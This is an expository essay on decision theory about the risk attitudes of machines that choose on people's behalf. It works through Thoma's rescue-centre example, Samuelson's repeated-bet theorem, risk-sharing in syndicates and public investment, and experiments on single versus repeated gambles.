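# Risk attitudes for machines that act on people's behalf, in single and repeated choices

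## The question, the terms and a running example

A risk attitude is the weight a chooser gives to the spread of a choice's possible results, and not only to their average. People differ in their risk attitudes, and ordinary morality allows much of this variation. Two careful people can face the same gamble, and one can take it while the other declines, without either making a mistake. A machine that makes risky choices for people also needs a risk attitude, whether its designer sets one on purpose or lets it emerge from training. Caution often looks reasonable in a single choice but wasteful across thousands of similar ones. Economists and philosophers have argued about this mismatch since the 1960s, at first without machines in mind.

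### A rescue centre that chooses once, and a hundred times

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, illustrates the mismatch with an invented case. An artificial rescue coordination centre has to send its team to one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1, the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Everything else that might matter morally is equal.

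The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. That is 1 life for Accident 1 and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 lives for Accident 2. A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value alone, and so sends the team to Accident 2. Thoma expects that many people, even with time to deliberate, would go to Accident 1 instead, and finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. For readers who disagree, Thoma lowers the chance of success at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected value is then 1.02 lives, so the risk-neutral chooser still gives up a certain rescue for an average gain of 0.02 lives, though it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person.

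Now suppose that somebody must make the same choice in n such cases, and that the cases are independent. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly n people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 3K people, where K is the number of successful attempts and has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one whenever K is less than n/3. With ten cases, that means three successes or fewer. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of success and failure, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have three successes or fewer, so the risky policy has about a 17% chance of saving fewer people.

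| Number of cases (n) | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Expected number saved by always choosing Accident 2 | Chance that always choosing Accident 2 saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Thoma gives the chance for a hundred cases only as below 0.5%, and judges that at this scale the safe policy is unreasonably cautious. The chance falls because the average lead of the risky policy grows faster than the spread of its results. The lead is half a life per case, so it grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.5 × √n. In a single case the lead is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so luck dominates. In a hundred cases the lead is 50 and the standard deviation only 15, and the risky policy would have to fall more than three standard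 deviations short of its average to do worse. (For small n the fall is uneven, since rescues at Accident 2 come in threes: the chance is 12.5% for three cases and 31% for four.)

The figures depend heavily on the outcomes being independent. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes this point with a series of bets all decided by a single coin toss. If one storm made every Accident 2 turn out the same way, the risky policy would save either 300 people or nobody, and its chance of doing worse would stay at 50% however many cases there were.

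How many cases are enough also depends on how much better the risky option is on average, and the number can be ten or tens of thousands. In the 34% version, the risky policy still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people after a hundred repetitions, and it takes roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance below 1%.

All of a hundred attempts could fail, in which case nobody would live. The probability of this is about 1 in 10³⁰, but such a small number doesn't settle the matter by itself. As Zhao remarks, a risk-averse person is someone who gives bad results more weight than their probability and badness would suggest. Telling such a person that the bad result is improbable may therefore assume the point in dispute.

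### Two reasons for caution

*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives the standard definition. A person is risk averse with respect to some good if she always prefers having a quantity of it for certain to any gamble with that quantity as its expected value. For example, a person who is risk averse about money would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. The definition covers both mild and severe risk aversion. Somebody who chooses Accident 1 is much more than mildly risk averse, because she accepts a third fewer lives saved on average in return for certainty.

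Such a preference can have two quite different sources. One is that the good itself matters less the more of it a person has. Thoma's example is a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. The gamble has the higher expected value, £150, but a second £100 usually matters less to a person than the first, and a third less again. Decision theorists express this with utilities, numbers that say how much each result counts for the chooser. The expected utility of an option is the same weighted average as before, taken over utilities instead of pounds:

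expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the x's are the possible results, the p's their probabilities and u the utility function. Let utility be the square root of the money received. The first £100 then adds 10 units of utility and the second only about 4. The certain £100 has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7, so a person who maximises expected utility takes the £100. Nothing in that calculation expresses a dislike of risk. The person averages over the possible results exactly as a risk-neutral chooser does, only in units that shrink as the money grows.

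Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson that uses the same numbers as the rescue centre example. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He turns down an even chance of ending up with three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he must be risk averse, but the gambler calls this nonsense. He says he has trained himself out of caution and refused the bet because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, while losing his only copy would matter.

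The other source of caution is an attitude to risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates the two sources with an example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy another cup just as much, but wants a very large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Only the second drinker is purely risk averse, meaning they accept less expected value for a narrower spread of results even though every unit of the good counts equally.

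The two sources are hard to separate when the choice involves money, since almost everybody's tenth thousand pounds matters less than the first, but much easier to separate when it involves lives. The third person the team rescues from Accident 2 has a life worth as much as the first person's, so value rises in proportion to the number of people saved, and diminishing value cannot explain a preference for Accident 1. Zhao gets the same effect with money by sending it to a charity. A game-show contestant has won $50,000, every $5 of which will buy one more mosquito net, and may risk it all on a 10% chance of $1 million. The gamble doubles the expected amount to $100,000 and each dollar does as much good as the last, yet declining the gamble still seems permissible.

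Somebody could resist this by using a curved utility function over lives. If the utility of saving x people is √x, Accident 1 scores 1 and Accident 2 scores 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87, so the cautious coordinator maximises expected utility. Many economists would accept that description, because for them utilities are just numbers that reproduce a person's consistent preferences. On this reading, as Thoma notes, a curve in the utility function no longer implies that the third life matters less and shows only that the person avoids the gamble. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this treats two distinct motives as one, and that anyone who uses the theory to give advice needs utilities that exist before the advised choice and don't depend on it. The objection is especially strong for machines, since a designer has to say what a result is worth before the machine has chosen anything. Thoma therefore takes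 utility to measure real value or the achievement of goals. On that reading, if all lives count equally, expected utility and expected value coincide in the rescue case, and expected utility theory requires Accident 2.

Anyone who wants to defend the cautious coordinator while holding that each life saved adds the same value must therefore change something other than the utilities. The best-known proposal is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which represents the attitude to risk with a separate function of the probabilities.

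### A machine as a proxy

The coordinator in Thoma's example is a machine, which raises the question of whose attitude to risk it should have. Thoma discusses machines that process information and decide without continuous human input, but lack the kind of agency that would make them morally responsible. The usual examples are self-driving cars, trading programs and nursing robots. Such a machine is a proxy. It decides on behalf of a person or body, called its principal, and considered human judgement remains the standard for its decisions.

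A human coordinator who goes to Accident 1 can say that she could not bear to risk saving nobody. A proxy is not entitled to appeal to its own attitude to risk in this way. If its choices are cautious, the caution has to be somebody's, or somebody has to justify it to the people at the accidents. Two principals who agree on every probability and on the value of every life can still disagree about where to send the team, so better sensors and probability estimates will not settle the matter. Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whether the principal is a low-level agent, such as the user or driver who would have faced the single choice without the machine, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control many machines' choices at once.

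AI models already differ in how they handle such choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure payoff and an even chance of a larger or a smaller one. The leading models of 2026 were mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which was even more cautious than Opus 5. The study did not try to separate a model's dislike of risk from any tendency to value each additional unit of payoff less, so a cautious answer could come from either.

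### What "many choices" can mean

The table above shows the number of cases but not who makes the choices or who lives with the results. Those details matter because "many choices" can describe at least three situations, and a reason to be risk neutral in one may not apply in another.

In one situation, a single person makes a long series of choices over a lifetime. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) starts from this situation, in which people choose careers, partners and cities, give to charities and buy concert tickets without knowing how things will turn out. The same person bears the gains and the losses, so a good result in one year can make up for a bad one in another. This is the natural setting for the long-run argument that a risk-averse person who faces enough independent gambles should choose almost as a risk-neutral one does. Real lives fit the table only loosely,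 because the choices differ in kind and size, and a person learns how the early ones went before she makes the later ones. Zhao's version of the argument allows for different gambles but not for a single one whose stakes far outweigh all the rest. Thoma's rescue could well be such a gamble for a human coordinator, who will seldom face a similar choice twice.

Sometimes several people share the result of one choice. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), stressed the difference between adding risks and subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses. If each owner of the company instead sells half of his shares to a new owner, the ships stay the same and each owner's exposure halves. Similarly, if a hundred people share Thoma's £300 gamble, each stands to receive £3 or nothing, against a certain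 £1. The chance of nothing is still 50%, but the stake is now so small that diminishing value hardly matters. If the hundred people pool a hundred independent gambles, the spread shrinks as well. Each then expects £150 and has only a 0.04% chance of receiving less than £100, the same figure as in the last row of the table. This works because money can be divided among people, which is not true of being rescued.

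The remaining situation is a designer's policy for many separate people. In a shorter article on the same problem, Thoma points out that whoever programs a nursing robot or a self-driving car settles hundreds or thousands of similar cases at once. In many areas nobody faced such a combined choice before, because rules and guidelines had only limited control over what individual drivers or medical staff did. The bottom row of the table shows the designer's totals, 150 lives against 100, but no single person experiences that total. If a hundred centres follow the rule of always going to Accident 2, a hundred people whom the teams could have saved for certain will die, and about 150 other people will live. The gains do not come back to those who lost, as they might over one person's lifetime, and the people at the accidents cannot share the result as the owners of an insurance company can. Whether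 a designer may still rely on the total is a different question from whether one person should rely on it in planning her own life.

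## Samuelson's bet of 1963: repeating a risk and sharing it

Paul Samuelson's 1963 paper grew out of a lunch at which he offered several colleagues a bet on one coin toss. Each could choose a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. One colleague, a distinguished scholar whom Samuelson does not name, declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. But he was willing to take 100 such bets. He explained that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that over a hundred he was "virtually sure to come out ahead".

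This is the rescue centre's choice with dollars in place of lives, since taking the bet means giving up a certain $100 for an even chance of $300 or nothing. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance (1 in 2,300) of losing money. That is also the chance that a hundred rescues do worse than the safe choice.

The pattern is common outside casinos. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson gives the example of a two-year laptop warranty. The seller makes money on warranties, so going without one is a favourable bet for the buyer. Stefánsson guesses that most people who might buy the warranty for one laptop would not buy it for a hundred laptops.

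Samuelson accepted the probabilities but objected that a small chance of loss is not enough to justify the bets, because the possible loss has also grown, from $100 to $10,000. A person who looks only at the chance of coming out ahead would also stake a million dollars on a 51% chance of winning another million. Such a person can even have circular preferences. Suppose option X gains $1 with probability 51% and otherwise loses $100, while option Z loses $1 with probability 51% and otherwise gains $100. X is more likely than not to beat doing nothing, and doing nothing is more likely than not to beat Z. But Z beats X unless X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which has only a 26% chance of happening.

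The colleague had in any case told Samuelson that he believed in maximising expected utility. Samuelson's theorem concerns people who do.

### The theorem and the assumption behind it

Let w be the colleague's present wealth and u his utility function. The theorem assumes that he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could have when the bet comes up. After 99 bets he could be anywhere between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer than now, so the assumption is that

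½u(x + 200) + ½u(x − 100) < u(x)

for every reachable x from w − 9,900 to w + 19,800. It then follows that he must refuse the series. Write Sₙ for his total winnings after n bets.

1. Suppose he has made 99 bets and knows how they came out. His wealth is now some x in the range. By the assumption, a hundredth bet would lower his expected utility, whatever x is.
2. Now suppose he does not yet know how the 99 bets will come out. The coin has no memory, so the hundredth bet is the same gamble after every possible result of the others. It lowers his expected utility in each of those cases, and so it lowers the average over all of them. A package of 100 bets is worse for him than a package of 99.
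3. The same reasoning makes 99 bets worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which by assumption is worse than none:

E[u(w + S₁₀₀)] < E[u(w + S₉₉)] < … < E[u(w + S₁)] < u(w)

where E stands for the expected value. So he should refuse 100 bets, and he should dislike them more than he dislikes one.

Samuelson's own sketch of the argument starts from the first bet. Lara Buchak has objected that a person who knows more bets are coming might have a reason to take the first. As Stefánsson points out, working backwards from the last bet avoids this objection, since no bets follow the last one.

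The argument depends on the assumption about wealth. If the colleague would accept the bet at even one reachable x, step 1 fails there and the chain may break. Stefánsson suggests that readers who share the colleague's preferences ask themselves whether they would accept the single bet if they had paid $10,000 less, or $20,000 more, off their mortgage. Many people would say no, which makes the assumption look harmless, but Samuelson warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem. Somebody who would take the bet when richer, and for whom losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad, might reasonably accept a long series.

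### People whose caution does not change with wealth

For one kind of person the assumption needs no checking. Constant absolute risk aversion is an attitude to bets that does not change with what has already been won or lost. Apart from risk neutrality, the only utility functions that express it have the exponential form

u(x) = −exp(−x/T)

where T is an amount of money called the risk tolerance. The larger T is, the bolder the person. Adding a sum c to the person's wealth multiplies every utility by the same positive number, exp(−c/T), and so leaves every preference between bets as it was.

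For Samuelson's bet, let

m = ½exp(−200/T) + ½exp(100/T)

The expected utility of the bet is −m, against −1 for declining, so the person accepts if m is below 1. Write y for exp(100/T). The condition m < 1 then becomes y³ − 2y² + 1 < 0, which factorises as (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) < 0. Since y is greater than 1, the person accepts only if y is below 1.618, the golden ratio, which means T must be above 100/ln 1.618, or about $208. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes a rule of thumb that gives a similar figure. Under this rule, a person's risk tolerance is roughly the amount r at which they are indifferent to an even chance of winning r or losing half of r. In this bet r is $200, so the rule puts the dividing line at about $200.

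With exponential utility, repeating a bet cannot change whether a person accepts it. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) shows that the expected utility of n independent bets is −mⁿ, and if m is above 1, so is every power of it. A person with T = $100 has an m of about 1.427, so she dislikes one bet as much as a certain loss of $35.54, and 100 bets as much as a certain loss of $3,554. The 100 bets have a 99.96% chance of leaving her ahead, but her dislike of losses grows so steeply that the remaining 0.04% outweighs it.

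The same holds for a rescue coordinator whose utility has this form in lives. If T is below 2.08 lives, the coordinator goes to Accident 1 in a single case and also in each of a hundred cases, saving 100 people in total when the alternative would save 150 on average. The coordinator's choices are consistent, but they look unreasonable over a hundred cases.

### Exceptions: Ross and Whelan

Most people's caution probably does vary with wealth. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets is compatible with expected utility theory and "quite usual". In the simplest exceptions, the utility function has a kink at the person's present wealth. Suppose someone counts each dollar gained from that point as 1 unit and each dollar lost as 2.5 units. One bet has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so she refuses it. Two bets have a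 ¼ chance of gaining $400, a ½ chance of gaining $100 and a ¼ chance of losing $200, which gives 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so she accepts them. The theorem does not apply to her because she would take the single bet at any wealth she could reach by winning or losing the first one.

Ross looked for utility functions that would lead a person to accept any long enough series of good bets, meaning independent bets whose expected gains all stay above some fixed positive amount. Exponential utility does not qualify, since for any T there is some good bet that the person refuses however many times it is repeated. Hammarlid asks the same question about a particular bet and utility function together, and describes two competing effects. As the series grows, a large total loss becomes less probable but also more painful, and the person eventually accepts if the pain grows more slowly than the probability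 shrinks. For Samuelson's bet the critical rate is the one found above, so anybody who always wants more money, and for whom the pain of losing L dollars grows no faster than exp(L/T) for some T above $208, will accept a long enough series.

So the colleague might have been consistent, but he would need a different kind of utility function from the one economists normally assume. They usually suppose that people become less cautious about a bet of fixed size as they grow richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that this assumption makes the colleague's choice harder to justify, even though he would probably grow richer as the series went on. The wealth above which such people accept a package of N bets rises with N. The following figures are for a person with wealth W and utility −1/W.

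| Number of Samuelson's bets in the package | Lowest wealth at which the person accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | $401 |
| 2 | $435 |
| 3 | $475 |
| 5 | $580 |
| 8 | $815 |
| 11 | $1,103 |

With $420, this person accepts one bet but refuses two. Winning the first would make her bolder, but losing it would make her more cautious, just when a second loss would hurt most. Some of the people Whelan describes would accept a package of twelve bets with a smaller edge (win $110 or lose $100) but would much prefer six.

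Whelan supports the result with algebra for small bets and with exact calculations for a standard family of utility functions. The calculations deserve more weight because the algebra relies on an approximation that can mislead. It implies that a person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent to one bet will refuse two, but under the exact formula, −mⁿ, she would be indifferent to any number. Whelan also excludes packages that could take all of a person's wealth, whereas Ross allowed unlimited losses. This restriction matters for long series, since everyone in the table who could cover the worst loss accepts a package of fourteen or more bets.

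Only people with more than $10,000 can therefore take a package of 100 bets. Whelan calculates how risk-averse the colleague would have to be if he had $10,001, using a coefficient γ of relative risk aversion, which is 2 for the person in the table. The colleague would need a γ above 48 to refuse one bet and above 8.5 to refuse a hundred, and empirical estimates are well below both. Even the figure of 8.5 comes almost entirely from the outcome in which he loses all hundred bets and has $1 left, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. No value of γ would make him refuse one bet and accept a hundred, and Whelan concludes that refusing the one bet is much stranger than accepting the hundred.

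Samuelson held his colleague to all 100 tosses. Whelan reports from work by Christian Gollier that if a person may stop at any point, someone who becomes less cautious as she gets wealthier will accept bets in a sequence that she would refuse if offered singly, because she can quit after losses and continue after wins. People can often stop early in ordinary life, but the colleague could hardly rely on this, since stopping early would defeat his appeal to the law of large numbers.

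### What refusing the single bet implies

Matthew Rabin's calibration result of 2000 supports the same point about the refusal without assuming a particular utility function. In a short version for Samuelson's bet, suppose somebody maximises expected utility, never values an additional dollar more than the one before it, and would refuse the bet at her present wealth and at any higher level. Refusing it now means the next $200 are worth less to her than the last $100 she already has. Refusing it when she is $200 richer means the $200 after those are worth less than half as much as the first $200, and each further $200 is again worth less than half as much as the $200 before. All the money she could ever win is then worth less than twice the first $200, and so less than the last $200 she already has. She must therefore turn down an even chance of losing $200 or winning any sum, however large.

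*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* reports a result of Rabin's: if Samuelson's colleague turned down the bet at every level of wealth because money has diminishing value, he would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. Almost nobody is that cautious. Diminishing value may explain why people insure their houses, but it cannot sensibly explain why they turn down a bet as small as Samuelson's at every level of wealth.

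Somebody who still finds both of the colleague's answers reasonable can give up expected utility theory. The psychologist Lola Lopes regarded the case as one of the strongest arguments against the theory. Stefánsson identifies event-wise dominance as the principle that must be rejected. Under this principle, if you prefer one option to another whichever of several events occurs, and those events cover all the possibilities, you should also prefer it before you know which will occur. Step 2 of the proof relies on this to get from "worse after every result of the first 99 tosses" to "worse now".

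Stefánsson gives an example in which a cautious person may reasonably break this principle, even though it sounds undeniable. One of a hundred numbered tickets will win. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If she learned that the winning ticket was among the first 34, she might choose B, which would then be certain to pay. If it was among the other 66, both options would pay nothing. But before she learns anything, she may prefer a 33% chance of $3,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, since neither offers security. B also seems to dominate A only when the first 34 tickets are treated as a single event. When each ticket is considered separately, A pays more on tickets 2 to 34. Similarly, in half of all possible sequences of tosses, the colleague wins the hundredth bet and is glad to have it.

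Stefánsson concludes that Samuelson's argument cannot show that pure risk aversion is irrational, because a purely risk-averse person already has reason to reject event-wise dominance. That seems right, though it only removes an objection to the colleague and gives no positive reason for his answers. Buchak's REU does not require event-wise dominance, so it allows a person to refuse one bet and accept a long series.

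### Sharing a bet instead of repeating it

Samuelson thought his colleague had a sound idea but should have asked for 100 bets of a hundredth the size, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. The table compares the offers for a person with constant absolute risk aversion and T = $100. The last column gives the certain gain or loss she would find exactly as good as each offer.

| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Equivalent certain amount |
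|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | −$35.54 |
| 100 bets, win $200 or lose $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$3,554 |
| 100 bets, win $2 or lose $1 | $50 | $15 | +$48.88 |

Any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough, because the function's curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Few people can divide a large risk into a hundred independent small ones, but they can often share it with other people.

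In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson worked out the theory of syndicates, his term for groups that must make one risky decision together and divide the resulting payoff. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser describe the basic case, in which all members are risk averse, agree about the probabilities and must all consent before the group acts. If the members have constant absolute risk aversion and divide the payoff efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members' risk tolerances.

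The derivation is short. Let member i have utility −exp(−x/Tᵢ), and let sᵢ(x) be the amount that she receives when the group's payoff is x. The division is efficient if no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off. An efficient division maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with some positive weight λᵢ for each. At every payoff x, an extra dollar must then add the same weighted utility whoever receives it, since otherwise moving a dollar from one member to another would raise the sum. So there is some g(x), the same for all members, with

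(λᵢ/Tᵢ) × exp(−sᵢ(x)/Tᵢ) = g(x)

Taking logarithms gives

sᵢ(x) = −Tᵢ ln g(x) + Tᵢ ln(λᵢ/Tᵢ)

The shares must add up to x. Adding these equations over all members, and writing T for T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, gives x = −T ln g(x) plus a constant. Solving for ln g(x) and putting it back into the equation for sᵢ gives

sᵢ(x) = (Tᵢ/T)x + cᵢ

where the cᵢ are fixed payments between members that add up to zero. Each member takes a fraction of the gamble in proportion to her risk tolerance. Her utility is then

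−exp(−sᵢ(x)/Tᵢ) = −exp(−cᵢ/Tᵢ) × exp(−x/T)

The first exponential is a positive constant, so it does not affect her preferences. The other factor is the utility function of a single person with risk tolerance T. Every member therefore ranks the group's gambles as that person would, and that person tolerates more risk than any member does alone.

Now let people with T = $100 share one of Samuelson's bets equally.

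| People sharing one bet | Each wins or loses | Equivalent certain amount for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 or $100 | −$35.54 |
| 2 | $100 or $50 | −$1.65 |
| 3 | $66.67 or $33.33 | +$13.97 |
| 10 | $20 or $10 | +$38.79 |
| 100 | $2 or $1 | +$48.88 |

Two people have a joint tolerance of $200, just short of the $208 they need to accept the bet. Three people have a joint tolerance of $300, so they should accept it. This means that a person who would refuse the bet however often Samuelson repeated it should still take a third of it, once. People with different tolerances, such as $50, $100 and $150, also have a joint tolerance of $300 if they take a sixth, a third and a half of the bet, respectively.

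The rule depends on efficient shares. Smith examines companies, where a manager decides for shareholders whose holdings are already fixed. A shareholder with tolerance Tᵢ who owns a fraction s of the company wants it to act with a tolerance of Tᵢ/s. If three people with T = $100 own 60%, 20% and 20% of a company, the largest owner wants it to act with a tolerance of $167 and refuse Samuelson's bet, while the other two want it to act with a tolerance of $500 and accept. Smith proves that a company acting in its shareholders' interests must have a tolerance somewhere between the lowest and the highest of these figures, but the proof doesn't determine which value in that range it should use.

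Smith concludes that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should take far more risk than decision analysts usually advise. One of the analysts' rules of thumb sets a company's risk tolerance at about a fifth of its market value. Managers who apply their own caution, or their department's, may turn down investments that nearly every owner would want.

Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result for the case where members disagree about the probabilities. They showed that dividing the payoff in fixed proportions, with fixed side payments, is enough for a syndicate to exist but not always necessary.

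### Public investment

Three people sharing a risk can be bolder than one, and Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a whole country sharing the risk of a public investment might be almost risk neutral. A person with risk tolerance T values a fairly small gamble with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) at about σ²/2T less than its expected value. If n such people share the gamble equally, each faces only 1/n² of the variance, so the reduction is about σ²/2n²T for each person and σ²/2nT in total, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a hundred people sharing Samuelson's bet, the formula gives a total reduction of $1.13, close to the exact figure of $1.12. Arrow and Lind concluded that a government should judge a public project by its expected net benefit alone.

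Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind as stressing that their result comes from distributing the risk of any one investment among a large number of people, not from a government's ability to pool many investments. Because the argument doesn't depend on repetition, a high-level agent could have good reason to be risk neutral about a dam that it will build only once.

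The conditions are demanding, however. Arrow and Lind assumed that the government collects all the benefits and pays all the costs before passing the net result on through taxes, that the project's returns are independent of people's other income, and that each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees listed ordinary projects that break these conditions. Returns on roads and basic industries rise and fall with national income. A public good is not divided into smaller shares as the population grows, because everybody gets the whole of it. An electricity grid has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of people it serves.

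Foldes and Rees found that taxes create another problem for the theorem. If an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes, the government collects more tax from them, and the revenue changes what other people pay or receive. A person's gain from the scheme may then depend on the same things as the rest of their income, even if the scheme's total return does not. Apart from some special cases, they could restore the result only by assuming that the state neither taxes the returns nor keeps any of them to finance its spending. They judged that the theorem applies in very few circumstances. Their criticism limits the claim that a government should ignore risk altogether, but the arithmetic of sharing still holds wherever people actually divide a loss.

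### Why people cannot share deaths and injuries

Foldes and Rees also mention costs that fall unavoidably on a small group. Death is the clearest example. Sharing a bet reduces the size of each person's loss but not the chance of it. If a machine will kill one of a hundred people and nobody knows which, each person's chance of dying is one in a hundred, but whoever dies still bears the full loss.

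The difference shows up even with money. Suppose a hundred people with T = $100 must bear a loss of $100 between them. If each pays $1, their utilities fall by about 1.005 units in total. If a lottery picks one person to pay the whole $100, that person's utility falls by 1.718 units. Adding more people brings the first figure closer to 1 but doesn't change the second. The group can choose to split a loss of money, but a death has to fall on one person.

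Compensation could close the gap if it fully made up for the loss, as Arrow and Lind assumed when they had the government pay all the costs. Insurers and taxpayers can divide an injured person's hospital bill and lost earnings among millions of people, and can support the family of someone who has died. But they cannot take on part of the pain or disability, and no payment reaches the person who died. Arrow and Lind acknowledged that assuming the government compensates every loss is unrealistic.

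A company that runs self-driving cars may therefore have good reason to be nearly risk neutral about its repair bills, because its shareholders and insurers share them. The same reasoning does not apply to the risk its cars impose on a pedestrian, because she alone would bear the injury if a car hit her.

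## How people choose once, repeatedly and for others: experiments since the 1980s

If a machine acting for people should follow considered human judgement, a designer might measure how cautious people are and make the machine equally cautious. That would work well if people had one steady attitude to risk. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they do, mostly with students and with small or imaginary sums of money.

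### One gamble or a series

Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, tested Lola Lopes's suggestion that people choose differently when a gamble is repeated. Some participants chose between a 99% chance of 100 guilders (about $50) and a 50% chance of 250 guilders. Others chose between a 20% chance of 100 guilders and a 10% chance of 250. In both pairs, the option with the larger prize has the higher expected value (125 guilders against 99, and 25 against 20). When the gamble was played only once, far more people chose that option in the second pair than in the first, where the alternative was almost certain.

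Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer both the 100 guilders in the first pair and the 250 in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.99u(100) > 0.5u(250), so 100 guilders must be worth more than half as much as 250, while the second means that 0.2u(100) < 0.1u(250), so they must be worth less than half as much. Psychologists call this pattern of preferences the certainty effect.

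It disappeared when participants chose for ten plays, because more of them took the riskier gamble in the first pair. A similar effect disappeared over 100 plays in a second experiment, which had prizes of 5,000 and 12,000 guilders. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) re-analysed the data in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* and found that repetition multiplied the odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value by 2.4 in the first experiment and by 5.4 in the second.

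However, Keren and Wagenaar had reduced the prizes in proportion to the number of plays. Their participants were therefore taking many small gambles in place of one large one, as Samuelson recommended, rather than the series of full-sized gambles that his colleague wanted.

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler studied series of bets that could lose money. Participants reacted to the amount they could lose on a single bet even when the distribution of total results stayed the same. Many who turned down a series accepted it once they saw that distribution. They seem to have refused at first because they had not worked out the likely total result. Workers also put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-term returns than after seeing one-year returns.

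Even people with some training find it hard to work out the combined results of repeated gambles. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business graduate students judged gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and made systematic mistakes. They correctly saw that the spread of the total grows with the number of plays. But how risky they found a gamble had little to do with that spread and followed how likely they thought a loss was.

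DeKay and colleagues later ran seven studies with 2,391 participants. They expected repetition to remove the certainty effect, as it had in 1987, but it only weakened the effect. Across the old and new experiments combined, the certainty effect and a related effect for very small probabilities were still 50–60% as large with repeated plays as with one.

The raw choices matter more for a proxy. In one problem, people chose between $60 for certain and an 80% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $80. The table shows how many people took the gamble, using counts from DeKay, Schley and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions*.

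| Participants who faced this choice | One play | 10 plays | 100 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 volunteers, online | 21% | 29% | 35% |
| 122 people on a university pavement | 18% | 31% | 38% |
| 165 psychology students, in a laboratory | 4% | 16% | 21% |

Repetition made people more willing to gamble, as it should according to the long-run argument, but most people in every group still chose the sure amount 100 times. They preferred $6,000 to a gamble with an expected total of $8,000 and only about a four-in-a-million chance of not paying more than $6,000. Diminishing value does not explain this. DeKay and colleagues tried utility functions of the form u(x) = xᵇ, with b from 0.01 to 3, and the gamble had the higher expected utility over 100 plays under all of them.

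Inattention could be part of the reason. In one of the studies, 73 participants could not say afterwards how many times the gamble would have been played, while 101 could. Yet the certainty effect was about as strong among those who knew. In another study, which paid out real money for one randomly selected choice, the researchers cut the prizes to 6 cents for certain or an 80% chance of 10 cents. They told 45 participants that 100 plays would pay 600 cents for certain with the first option and about 800 cents with the second, with a 90% chance of between 730 and 860. Of the 45, 26 took the 600 cents. They may not have thought very hard with only about two dollars at stake, but they did not have to do any arithmetic.

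It is unclear why information changed many minds in 1999 but fewer here. One difference is that Benartzi and Thaler's participants could lose money, while DeKay's problem offered a guaranteed gain. The rescue centre's choice also has a guaranteed option, so it is more like DeKay's.

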